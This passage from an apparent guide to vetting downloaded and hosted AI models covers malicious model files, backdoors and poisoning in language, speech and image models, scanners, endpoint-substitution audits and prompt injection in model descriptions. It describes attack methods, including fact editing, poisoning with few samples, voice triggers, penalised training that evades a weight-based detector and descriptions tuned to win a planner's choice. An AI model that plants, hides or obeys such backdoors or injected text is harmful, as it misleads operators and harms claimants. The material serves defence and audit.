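|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Restricted loading | 84 (100%) | 51 (20.2%) |
| ModelAudit | Scanning | 82 (97.6%) | 91 (36.1%) |
| PickleScan | Scanning | 79 (94.0%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelScan | Scanning | 75 (89.3%) | 16 (6.3%) |
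| ModelShield | Watching the model run | 47 (56.0%) | 0 (0%) |

ModelShield's detection rate looks poor partly because 28 of the 84 files it missed did no harm. One was mislabelled, four were broken, and 23 did only harmless things when they ran, such as printing a message. ModelShield caught 52 of the other 56 once the researchers had installed some missing software. The last four were written for Windows, which the tool does not support.

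The test set also makes the scanners look more useful than they would be on a hub, because a quarter of its files are malicious. When Ali and Case ran the scanners on 10,000 models from their survey, only eight of the 565 warnings were correct. ModelShield caught five of those eight. Of the other three, two crashed before their harmful code could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing else with it.

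That many false alarms would overwhelm a small team running a large filtered hub. At the same rate, the insurer's dozen models would produce about 0.7 warnings, so its staff could investigate every one. Running ModelShield as well adds little time, since half of the models took 12.3 seconds or less. Ali and Case recommend using both methods, because a scanner can find harmful code that a short test can easily miss, such as code that runs only on a particular input or date.

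### Screening harbour/phone-calls

Suppose the insurer wants to add harbour/phone-calls to its catalogue. It downloads one exact version to a test machine and finds five files.

| File | Purpose | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | Weights of the transcription model | Keep |
| pytorch_model.bin | Pickle copy of the same weights | Delete |
| config.json | Settings for the loading software | Keep, and update the software |
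| line_noise.py | Python code that reduces noise on the line | Give to an engineer to read |
| speakers.bin | Pickle file of a small model that separates the two speakers | Investigate |

The engineer finds that line_noise.py contains a short calculation that adjusts the sound. The insurer writes the same calculation into its own software and deletes the file, so it can keep "trust_remote_code" off.

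The scanners flag speakers.bin, and PyTorch's restricted loader won't open it. The file calls a function from the audio library that harbour used to build the model. The call may be harmless, but the insurer shouldn't turn off the protection to find out. Instead, the insurer uses PickleBall to draw up a list of permitted functions for that library. If the file loads under those restrictions, staff save its weights in safetensors format and delete the pickle file. PickleBall may still block the file, as it blocked about a fifth of the harmless models in the tests. If so, the insurer can ask harbour for a safetensors version or do without speaker labels in its transcripts.

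Staff then run both models on invented phone calls and record what the models do. The attacker behind the fake Qwen2 models eventually released a version that could escape from a container and take over the server running it, so the insurer uses a separate machine that holds no claims or passwords. That machine blocks outside connections but records any attempt to make one. A transcription model needs only to read its own files and the recording and return a transcript. If this one tries to contact an outside address or start another program, the insurer rejects it and reports it to Hugging Face.

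If the models pass, the insurer copies the remaining files into its own storage. Converting the speaker model changed its hash, so any signature from harbour no longer covers it. The insurer records the new hash in its catalogue and signs the file itself.

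## Testing for harmful behaviour trained into a model

Even if harbour/phone-calls has passed every check on its files, somebody may have deliberately trained its weights to produce errors in some transcripts. A scanner that looks for dangerous code would not detect this.

A backdoor changes a model's behaviour only when the input contains its trigger, which can be a phrase, a sticker in a photograph or one person's voice. A targeted edit works without a trigger and makes the model give a false answer to everybody who raises a particular subject.

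The best-known targeted edit is described in *PoisonGPT* (2023), by Huynh and Hardouin of Mithril Security, a company that was developing a way to prove where models come from. They altered GPT-J-6B, an open language model from EleutherAI, using ROME, a method that adjusts a model's weights to change a single fact. They used it to change the model's answer for "first man who landed on the moon" to "Yuri Gagarin". On ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1%. ToxiGen was unlikely to expose a false fact about the moon, but a test of general knowledge could easily miss one altered fact too.

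Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model under the look-alike name "EleuterAI". Hugging Face disabled the repository after they announced what they had done. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but had not mentioned the upload. A similar edit to the insurer's translation model could make it translate the Portuguese for "scratched" as "crushed" in every letter. A tester who happened to check that word would find the error, but to find a backdoor they would also need the right trigger.

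### How little poisoned data a backdoor needs

An attacker can train harmful behaviour into a model without access to its weights by planting examples in the data that an honest developer uses for training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, in each of which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

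The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data, both when models learned to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and when researchers fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. A reputable publisher could therefore sign and release a poisoned model without knowing it.

Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can strengthen the effect of the poisoned data, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. They then repeated the training with 100,000 more lists, which the ordinary model had written for other users. This time the copy answered in German to 72%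 of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

In the first training set, the name Michael and the task of listing numbers always appear together. The model can link German to the task, which does not come up in ordinary conversation. The added lists show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues propose a formula for the share of the behaviour that carries over to prompts containing the trigger:

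*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* set how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *L* ≈ 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises *L* to 76%, while adding unrelated ones (*q* = 0) leaves it at 3%.

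The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues trained it on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". It then classified 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. Adding 9,000 clean examples of 0 to 4 to the training data raised that share to 60.5%.

Clarke and colleagues tested only small models, and mostly with one trigger name, so the effect may differ in larger models or with other names. Even so, a developer who tests a suspect dataset by itself may underestimate the danger. If the insurer trains a model on a mixture of bought recordings and its own calls, it needs to test the finished model.

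### Backdoors in speech and image models

Three of the four subtasks in the insurer's example involve sound or images. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) showed that a person's natural voice can be the trigger for a speech model. They first trained models to tell speakers apart, then to alter the transcripts of one target's speech. For each target, they used two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of cloned speech. The target does not have to say anything unusual, and the attacker needs no access to the calls.

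When the target was the actor Judi Dench, a poisoned version of OpenAI's Whisper-medium output "I am hacked" for 90.2% of her clips and 1.7% of other people's. When the target was one of four other actors, the success rate ranged from 49.9% to 67.7%.

A subtler version added or removed a "not", and succeeded on 35% of Dench's clips where such a change was possible. In the insurer's example, it could delete the "not" from the caller's statement about the front door. In another test, the model altered 93.2% of her transcripts by adding an instruction to transfer $5,000. AI agents that received a sample of these transcripts made the transfer in 47.9% to 82.3% of cases, depending on the agent.

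Telephone-quality sound cut the success of the "I am hacked" attack to 53.2% on average, but results varied so widely between training runs that the insurer can't rely on phone audio for protection. The attacks also made Whisper less accurate for everyone. On one benchmark, its share of wrong words rose from 6.7% to 13.2% with the fixed phrase and to 19.7% with the altered negations. An ordinary accuracy test might reveal such a drop if the insurer knew how the clean model scored. Parakeet, an Nvidia speech model, lost much less accuracy, at most 1.57 percentage points on any of three benchmarks.

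In image models, a trigger can be a small patch, a filter over the whole picture or an ordinary object. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes an image classifier with 16 backdoors. The four patch triggers worked on 92% to 98% of images, while everyday objects such as a fork or a potted plant worked on 17.6% to 42.8%. If an insurer's photo model had a patch backdoor, a dishonest garage could put a particular sticker on a car to make the model report severe damage.

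### What random testing can find

Suppose a trigger appears in one of every 10,000 inputs. The probability that *n* random tests include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

For 1,000 tests this is about 9.5%. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 tests, or 2,500 hours of listening if each test is a five-minute call that somebody must compare with its transcript. The calculation also assumes that the backdoor works every time. If it works only half the time, the insurer needs about 60,000 tests.

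Some backdoors are easier to trigger by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested language models trained to leak users' data when certain words appeared together. Two-word combinations activated the backdoor in 0.2% to 0.3% of ordinary queries. At 0.3%, a tester who tried 1,000 random queries would have about a 95% chance of triggering the backdoor at least once, but would still have to notice the leak. A standard conversation benchmark would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor, since the models' scores fell by less than 1%.

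Random testing cannot find a secret trigger that never occurs naturally, however many tests the operator runs. There are also too many possible triggers to guess. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives the example "Quartz ledger:", which one model's software splits into four tokens (pieces of text). That model has 49,152 possible tokens, so there are nearly 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of the same length. Tests will also miss a voice trigger, because recordings made by the insurer's staff will not contain the target's voice.

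An operator has four main alternatives to random testing:

| Method | What the operator needs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor scanner | Usually the weights, and a scanner for that kind of model | Find signs of a backdoor before use |
| Comparison with the base model | Both sets of weights, and sometimes other clean versions of the base | Find suspicious changes |
| Agreement between models | A second, independently made model | Catch some harmful outputs during use |
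| Retraining | Clean examples and computing power | Weaken or remove a backdoor without finding it |

### Backdoor scanners

TrojAI ran contests in which scanners had to tell poisoned models from clean ones. One of the most successful approaches was trigger inversion, which searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. Reese and colleagues report scores as AUC, the probability that a scanner ranks a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect scanner scores 1. Across rounds, the best trigger-inversion scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.93 for image classifiers and from 0.93 to 0.96 for models that locate objects in pictures.

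BAIT, a scanner for language models, searches for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. It tries different opening words and checks whether the same continuation becomes suspiciously likely across many unrelated prompts. Its average score was 0.98 on 125 language models, about half of which were poisoned.

These results depend on the backdoors being strong. In TrojAI's main language-model contest, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time, and the four best scanners scored a perfect 1. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. A weak backdoor may be enough for an attacker who can try many times. Scanners also wrongly flagged clean models that had learned bad shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass.

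Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses training data a model has memorised. When the scanner prompts a poisoned model with special markers from its chat template, the model may output pieces of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then ranks these pieces, partly by how much they dominate the model's attention and narrow its range of replies.

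The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Thirteen is a small sample, and even a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about one time in 18. The backdoors in this test all produced fixed outputs, and Microsoft acknowledges that backdoors with more varied outputs are harder to reconstruct.

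Broad triggers may also be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the sampling idea behind Microsoft's scanner, though not the whole scanner, on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor.

The insurer could use trigger inversion on its photo model, and Microsoft's scanner on its translation model if that is a kind of language model the scanner works on. The TrojAI and Microsoft results don't help it judge harbour/phone-calls, because TrojAI did not cover speech and Microsoft tested only language models.

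### Comparison with the base model

If a model's author claims to have copied or fine-tuned another model, the operator can compare the two models' weights. PoisonGPT was supposed to be GPT-J-6B, so this comparison would have exposed that it had been edited. Suspicious changes are harder to pick out in a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning changes many weights for legitimate reasons.

Khilar's method measures how strongly the changes in a model's early layers affect each token. It compares these effects with those in about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model, then returns the token that stands out most. This search doesn't require running the suspect model. For the phrase "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger". An auditor can then try likely phrases containing that word.

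Khilar fixed the method in advance and tested it on 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 cases. In a separate detection test, a version of the method that adjusted for the overall size of the changes flagged none of six clean models.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar trained backdoored models with a penalty for the changes that the method measures, the method failed on both designs tested, and the backdoors still worked every time. The largest models in the main tests had about half a billion weights, so the method's performance on much larger ones is unknown. Khilar also cites proofs that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient examination of the weights can detect.

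Khilar's method ranks text tokens, so the insurer can't apply it directly to recorded speech. Instead, the insurer can run harbour/phone-calls and its base, openear/multi-base, on the same recordings and listen wherever the transcripts differ. This could expose a general change in behaviour, but it would miss a backdoor triggered by the target's voice unless that voice was on one of the recordings. The comparison also depends on accurate records of which base the model was trained from, and it may miss a backdoor already in the base because both transcripts could show the same effect.

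### Agreement between models

The insurer can also transcribe every call with two models and send important differences to a person. If harbour/phone-calls has been poisoned and drops the word "not" from a claimant's statement, voxline/english-large will probably keep it. The insurer doesn't have to guess the trigger beforehand, because it compares the two transcripts of the call that contains it.

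The main drawback is that transcripts will often differ because of ordinary errors. On recordings from the European Parliament, clean versions of Whisper-medium and Parakeet each got about one word in eight wrong. The insurer should therefore compare only details that could affect a claim, such as negations, names and amounts of money.

The two models also need separate origins. openear/multi-base would be a poor choice to pair with harbour/phone-calls, because one is derived from the other and they could share a backdoor. Models from different publishers can also share a backdoor if they were trained on the same poisoned data.

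*SpecGuard* (2026) uses a similar comparison within a language-model system. A small draft model predicts the main model's next words, and a low rate of correct predictions may mean that a trigger is active. The check can miss a backdoor that both models have learned, and short answers to harmless questions can cause false alarms.

### Retraining

Training a model further on clean examples can remove a backdoor that nobody has found. Krčo and colleagues tested this on poisoned versions of Whisper-medium that targeted two actors. Before retraining, the backdoors worked on 55.4% and 66.4% of the actors' clips. Afterwards they worked on at most 2.3%, even when the retraining recordings did not include the target's voice.

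The results were worse for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a language model that accepts speech. Retraining on the European Parliament recordings reduced one backdoor's success rate from 41.8% to 19.2%, but the other's only from 50.9% to 45.7%. Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method can guarantee that a backdoor is completely removed. Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean and poisoned examples in a single round of training, so their finding does not show that retraining makes backdoors stronger.

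Fine-tuning can also activate harmful behaviour. *Watch your steps* (2025) showed that an attacker can prepare a language model to behave normally until a user fine-tunes it on harmless data. The model then starts to misbehave, for example by inserting advertisements that nobody requested.

Retraining harbour/phone-calls on trusted recordings of the insurer's own calls is worth trying, particularly if the model's design resembles Whisper's. The insurer should treat the retrained model as a new one, with its own hash and a fresh set of tests, and keep comparing its transcripts with those from voxline/english-large.

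## Measuring what a model can do instead of trusting its description

A model can pass every check on its files and weights and still do its job badly. Even an honest description is a poor guide to how well a model will perform, because many authors publish no test results, and those who do have usually tested on different material from the operator's. The operator can learn more by running the candidate models on a sample of its own work.

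### How well downloads and model cards predict performance

Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, tested 500 popular Hugging Face models that label text as positive, negative or neutral. They ran the models on tweets, product reviews and sentences about finance. For each model they calculated F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses examples of a category or puts the wrong ones in it. Correlations between the models' ranking by downloads and their ranking by F1 ranged from 0.09 to 0.27, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same data, the correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.21.

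Part of this weakness comes from testing models on work they were not meant for. One of the study's examples of an overrated model ranked 12th by downloads but 266th by F1 on the easier tweets. It is a German model, and the tweets were in English. A planner that filtered models by language would not choose it for this task.

Four people also checked each model's card against the 39 items in Hugging Face's template. About 80% of the cards lacked details of the model and its training, 74% had nothing on evaluation, and 96% had nothing on bias, risks and limitations. For 23% of the models, the reader could not tell what the output meant, because the model returned labels such as "Label0" without explanation.

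Model cards look better in other samples. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards of many types. They also found usage information under 97 different headings, which may help explain why the tool Erfan and colleagues used never found a statement of intended use.

The most quoted figure from Kadasi and colleagues is that 88% of authors overstated their models' performance. This figure covers only about 130 to 200 of the 500 models, depending on how the exclusions overlap. About 60% of the model cards had no score to check, and the researchers excluded other models that used a different measure or failed to run. The models with overstated performance therefore make up roughly a quarter to a third of the 500.

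The researchers also couldn't repeat the model authors' own tests, because almost none of the authors had identified their test data. They used similar public data instead, and 88% of the models scored lower than the figures on their cards. Models with honestly reported scores could easily be among the 88%, since models tend to do best on material like their training data. The finding is still a warning to operators, whose material will also differ from the author's. When the researchers tried the models on 1,000 Reddit comments, mostly about politics, the average F1 was 0.41, compared with 0.74 on the cards.

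Published scores for larger models are also hard to check. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences in prompts and settings probably caused some of this, but 96.5% of the results lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test.

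A model's popularity is some evidence of its quality. In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) scored more than 2,000 models from four families, each descended from one well-known language model. In each family, the best of the popular official versions ranked between 30th and 62nd, while a random pick would have ranked between about 145th and 318th on average. An operator who takes the popular model will usually avoid the bad ones but miss the best.

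The best model for a task can be much better than the popular one. In the family descended from Llama-3.1-8B, a rarely downloaded model got 96.0% of school maths problems right, against 83.2% for the popular version, at the same running cost. Over 90% of the overlooked high scorers had no documentation of the relevant results, so a planner could not have found them by reading model cards. Some of these models may have ranked highly by luck or because their training data included the benchmark's questions, so an operator should confirm the results on new questions.

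A long model card is a better sign of popularity than of quality. In the sentiment study, card completeness correlated at 0.62 with downloads but at most 0.23 with F1. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, also found that the popular models among the 66,909 they studied had longer cards, with more code examples and links. They point out that download counts include automatic retrievals by software. Downloads and likes, the hub's two measures of popularity, correlated at only 0.36.

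### Planners that choose by popularity or name

In *Cost-Aware Model Orchestration for LLM-based Systems*, Smirnova, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) tested how a planner uses this information. They ran HuggingGPT's code with GPT-4o-mini as the planner and 26 models for four kinds of image task, and measured each model's accuracy and energy use themselves.

The planner had five models to choose from for captioning pictures, and it chose ViT-GPT2 for every captioning prompt. Another of the models, BLIP-Capt-B, produced captions that matched reference captions more closely (a score of 0.315, compared with 0.284 for ViT-GPT2) and used slightly less energy per caption (12.5 joules, compared with 12.7). ViT-GPT2 had 219 likes, while BLIP-Capt-B had 44. The planner mentioned the likes in its written reason for 87% of these choices.

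The researchers then removed likes and downloads from the descriptions. The planner switched to a larger version of BLIP for nearly 97% of the captioning prompts, although that model was barely more accurate than ViT-GPT2 (0.286) and used more energy (17.2 joules). For questions about images, it kept choosing a model that scored about 0.41 when another scored about 0.53.

Without popularity figures, the planner relied on what it had learned in training about the models' names. It chose the object detector DETR-ResNet-101 over DETR-ResNet-50 and wrote that the first "generally provides better performance", a claim that appeared in neither description. It was right in this case, and the model it chose was the most accurate of the six detectors. But a planner can learn this way only about models that existed when its training data was collected. It will have learned nothing about harbour/phone-calls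 beyond what the word "phone" suggests.

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current planners may choose better, but the evidence on them is thin. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) describes a pilot study in which GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B each assigned work to four language models, with instructions to get the best results at the lowest cost. GPT-5 gave 98% of the work to itself or to GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-8B gave 73% of it to GPT-5. The strongest model may have been the right choice for many of these tasks, so the percentages don't show how many choices were bad. The pilot also didn't test the effect of likes and downloads.

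### Choosing by measured scores

Smirnova and colleagues' remedy is to take the choice of model away from the planner. The planner still identifies the type of task, but ordinary software then picks the model from a table of measurements. For a task of type *t*, it chooses the model *m* that has the highest

accuracy(*m*), subject to type(*m*) = *t* and energy(*m*) ≤ *E*

where *E* is the energy left in a budget that the operator sets for each period. If no model fits the budget, the software waits and tries again.

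The table shows the highest accuracy that this method reached on each task, compared with HuggingGPT's usual method.

| Task | Accuracy, planner's choice | Accuracy, measured choice | Gain in points | Energy per request, planner's choice | Energy per request, measured choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | 28.60% | 31.55% | 2.95 | 17.58 J | 21.68 J |
| Questions about images | 40.62% | 52.54% | 11.92 | 6.50 J | 7.10 J |
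| Object detection | 65.00% | 71.26% | 6.26 | 7.00 J | 7.20 J |
| Image generation | 34.20% | 35.10% | 0.90 | 193.33 J | 431.64 J |

The gain in image generation took more than twice the energy, which few operators would think worthwhile. In captioning, a tighter budget gave almost the same accuracy (31.50%) and used 12.54 joules, less than the planner's own choices. Picking a model took 7.2 milliseconds instead of 4.51 seconds, because the software did not have to send a list of descriptions to a language model and wait for the reply.

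These comparisons used only 100 prompts from each dataset, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap for every task except object detection. The researchers also measured the models on the same datasets that supplied the prompts. An operator will see similar gains only if it measures models on material much like its daily work.

Better model selection does not correct a bad plan. In the same study, the planner split 99.2% of the object-detection prompts into two subtasks when one was enough. The answers to those prompts were right 20.1% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the few prompts it handled as a single subtask. An operator should therefore test the whole system as well as each model.

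### Building a test from the operator's own work

To test its photo model, the insurer might start by drawing 200 photographs at random from the last year's claims and asking two assessors to record, separately, which panel is damaged in each. A third assessor settles any disagreement. If the first two often disagree, the insurer needs a clearer definition of the task before it tests any model. In the Reddit test, the labellers' agreement was only 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, so some of the models' apparent errors may have been doubtful labels.

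The insurer also has to decide what counts as a correct answer. The usual measure for transcription is the share of words that are wrong, but the insurer could instead count a transcript as correct only if it keeps every detail that could affect the claim. It should choose this rule before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick a rule that favours a particular model.

The insurer can test local models on real recordings, but should use invented claims for remote ones.

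Testing every candidate on all 200 items may take too long. Kahana and colleagues search a large group more quickly by giving every model the same few questions, keeping the best 100, and then repeatedly halving the group while giving the remaining models more questions. Every model gets the same questions because a weak model could otherwise look good by getting easier ones. With an average of 50 questions per model, the search typically found one of the top few models in its family.

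The insurer might begin with 40 transcription models and ten calls. It should score the last few models on calls it didn't use in the earlier rounds. The best scorer among 40 models has usually had some luck, so its score on the calls used to select it will be too high.

### When the card has 92% and the test gives 82%

Suppose the author of a photo model reports on its card that it identifies the damaged panel 92% of the time. On the insurer's 200 photographs it gets 164 right, which is 82%. Another 200 photographs would give a slightly different figure, so the insurer calculates a 95% confidence interval:

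*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.82 ± 1.96 √(0.82 × 0.18/200) ≈ 0.82 ± 0.053

The model's accuracy on this kind of photograph is probably between about 77% and 87%. If it were 92%, a result as low as 164 would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. The author may have honestly measured 92% on sharp, well-lit pictures, but claimants take theirs at the roadside in the rain.

A larger sample would narrow the interval only slowly, and reaching ±3 points would take about 630 photographs. Accuracy estimates for small groups within the sample are much less certain. If 20 of the photographs were taken at night and the model gets 12 of them right, its accuracy at night could be from about 39% to 78%. If the insurer gets many claims with night photographs, it should add more of them to the sample and report their score separately so that the additions don't distort the overall figure.

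Suppose a second model gets 172 of the same 200 right. To compare the two, the insurer can count only the photographs that one model got right and the other got wrong. Say the second model alone was right on 14 and the first alone on 6. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 12% of the time. The insurer can label more photographs to settle the question, or take the cheaper model.

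The result goes into the catalogue beside the model's hash:

| Catalogue field | Entry for the first photo model |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the card | 92%, test data not stated |
| Measured accuracy | 82% (77% to 87%), 164 of 200 |
| Known weakness | Night photographs, 12 of 20 |
| Test set and date | Damage photographs, version 3, November 2026 |
| Cost and time | Pence and seconds per photograph |
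| Next test | February 2027, or any change of version |

The routing software can then reject any model below a minimum score and choose the best of the rest that fits the budget. If each model has one overall score, the software will pick the same photo model every time. These scores don't show whether choosing a model separately for each request would work better.

A pinned model's work can change even though its weights don't. Claimants buy new cars and phones, and the insurer may start selling policies in another country. Testing every three months on a fresh sample would catch large changes. With 200 photographs each time, the insurer has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 82% to 70%, but it could easily miss a fall of five points. Claims handlers' corrections can give an earlier warning. The insurer should also retest after any update to the software that runs the model, and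 much more often if the model runs on somebody else's machines.

### When an endpoint serves a different model

Even honest providers offer different services under the same model's name. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that providers of the same open models differed in speed, in the length of text they accepted and in how they reported errors. A provider that accepts only short texts might be unable to translate a long letter from a garage. For a model reached over a network, the catalogue entry and the test behind it should therefore cover one provider's endpoint, the address to which the insurer's software sends requests.

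Some providers seem to serve a different model from the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial resellers of well-known language models. They used a fingerprinting tool, which sends a set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Of 24 endpoints at three resellers, 11 (45.83%) did not match the advertised model. Two of the three endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. These resellers are not typical of the market, because the researchers excluded services that disclose their suppliers. However, a company may not know that its own supplier buys from such a reseller.

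Passing the fingerprint check did not guarantee accurate answers. All three resellers' endpoints for Gemini-2.5-flash matched the right model, yet they answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% for Google's own service. The researchers could not establish why.

An accuracy test can also miss a substitution. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini matched a cheap open model, Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o-mini scores 44.61% on a set of science questions and Qwen2.5-7B scores 42.93%. The gap only becomes clear on competition maths, where they score 14.44% and 3.33%. An operator needs to check both how well an endpoint works and whether it behaves like the named model.

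Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical way to make the second check. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how alike the answers are. Two answers to a prompt are more alike if they have the same piece of text in more positions. The distance between the two sets of answers is

*D* = *S*(trusted, trusted) + *S*(endpoint, endpoint) − 2*S*(trusted, endpoint)

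where *S* is the average likeness between answers from the two sources named. If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources will be about as alike as answers from one source, and *D* will be close to zero. To find out how large *D* could be by chance, the auditor mixes all the answers together, divides them at random into two groups and recalculates *D*, many times over. A real *D* larger than 95% of these values suggests that the sources differ.

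With about 250 answers from each source, the test detected typical changes to a model 77.4% of the time. When the researchers ran it on 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in 2024, for under $1 each, 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

A model may test as different even when its provider isn't cheating, because the provider may store the weights less precisely to save money or add a hidden mark to the output. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, identify models by asking them for random numbers, which each model produces with its own biases. They found differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same model, and attribute these to lower precision and differences in low-level software.

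A provider can also save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this that allows for honest differences in settings. The auditor runs the named model and calculates how surprising each of the endpoint's answers would be if that model had written it. Honest differences tend to make all the answers more or less surprising together, so the test first corrects for any shift across the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still very surprising.

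With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, the test detected a provider that had swapped 10% of its answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. In the same conditions, the older test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin never detected a 10% swap. But in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the new test also never detected a 10% swap, even with 400 requests.

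The auditor needs its own copy of the weights for this test, so it works only for open models. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose an audit that can also cover private models, provided that the company running them cooperates. It works in four steps:

1. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which fixes the model without revealing it.
2. With each answer, the provider also commits to the scores that the model gave to possible next words.
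3. The auditor sends requests that look like ordinary ones, and asks for proof only after the answers arrive.
4. The provider proves how far its recorded scores are from those that the committed model would give at full precision.

Rounding errors produce small distances, and a different model produces large ones. The provider has to prove only a few answers because it can't tell in advance which ones the auditor will pick. If it cheats on 10% of requests and the audit recognises just 1% of the cheated answers, the number of requests needed for a 95% chance of catching it is

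*N* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

In Guo and colleagues' tests, the audit detected at least 1.3% of answers from a less precise copy of the model and at least 42% of answers from a substitute model. At the 42% rate, about 70 requests would be enough to detect the substitution. Keeping the necessary records slowed the provider's service by 1% or less. The proofs took hundreds of times longer than the original answers, which is practical only because proofs are rarely produced.

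The commitment shows that the provider has kept using one model, but not that the model performs well. The provider also has little reason to take part in the audit unless a large customer insists, so the insurer may have to require it in its contract.

All of these tests are for language models. If the insurer uses a remote model to read photographs or transcribe calls, it can send the same invented examples every week and compare the results with earlier ones. It can also run the *API-TAIL* test on a remote translation model with open weights. It should send test requests through its normal account and mix them with real work, because a provider that recognised them could use the right model only for the tests.

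If a test suggests that something has changed, the insurer should ask the provider about its settings and rerun its own test letters. If the translations have got worse, the insurer should remove the endpoint from the catalogue, even if the provider has an innocent explanation.

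## Protecting the choice from descriptions written to win it

An operator can measure every model in its catalogue and still let the planner choose among them by reading descriptions that the models' authors wrote. A description can contain useful evidence, such as error rates by accent for harbour/phone-calls. But it is also part of the planner's prompt, alongside the operator's instructions, so its wording can change the choice even when it adds no information.

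A model's author usually gains when a planner picks it. The owner of a hosted model earns money from each call, and the maker of a malicious one receives the claimant's data. Planners tend to pick popular models even when nobody is trying to mislead them, and an author can exploit such habits.

### Instructions, praise and tuned wording

The crudest method is to put an instruction for the planner in the description. This is a form of prompt injection, in which text that a language model should treat as information contains commands.

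A description's author can also exaggerate, as talkscribe/pro-v3's does. Other authors might claim thousands of satisfied users or a famous company's approval. Such descriptions contain no commands, and many honest developers write this way too.

The third method is trial and error. The author tries several descriptions on a planner, counts how often the planner picks each one, and has a language model write new versions of the best. The resulting description can look like ordinary documentation, and the author doesn't need to know why it works.

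It is even simpler to copy a rival's text, as the maker of the fake Privacy Filter did. The test conditions in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) include exact copies and copies with added claims of official approval.

A model's description can even influence the choice between other models. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) warns that when a planner makes a strange choice, the chosen tool may be harmless and the text that caused the choice may belong to another tool. An operator who removes only the chosen tool may therefore leave the cause in place.

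### Experiments with tools

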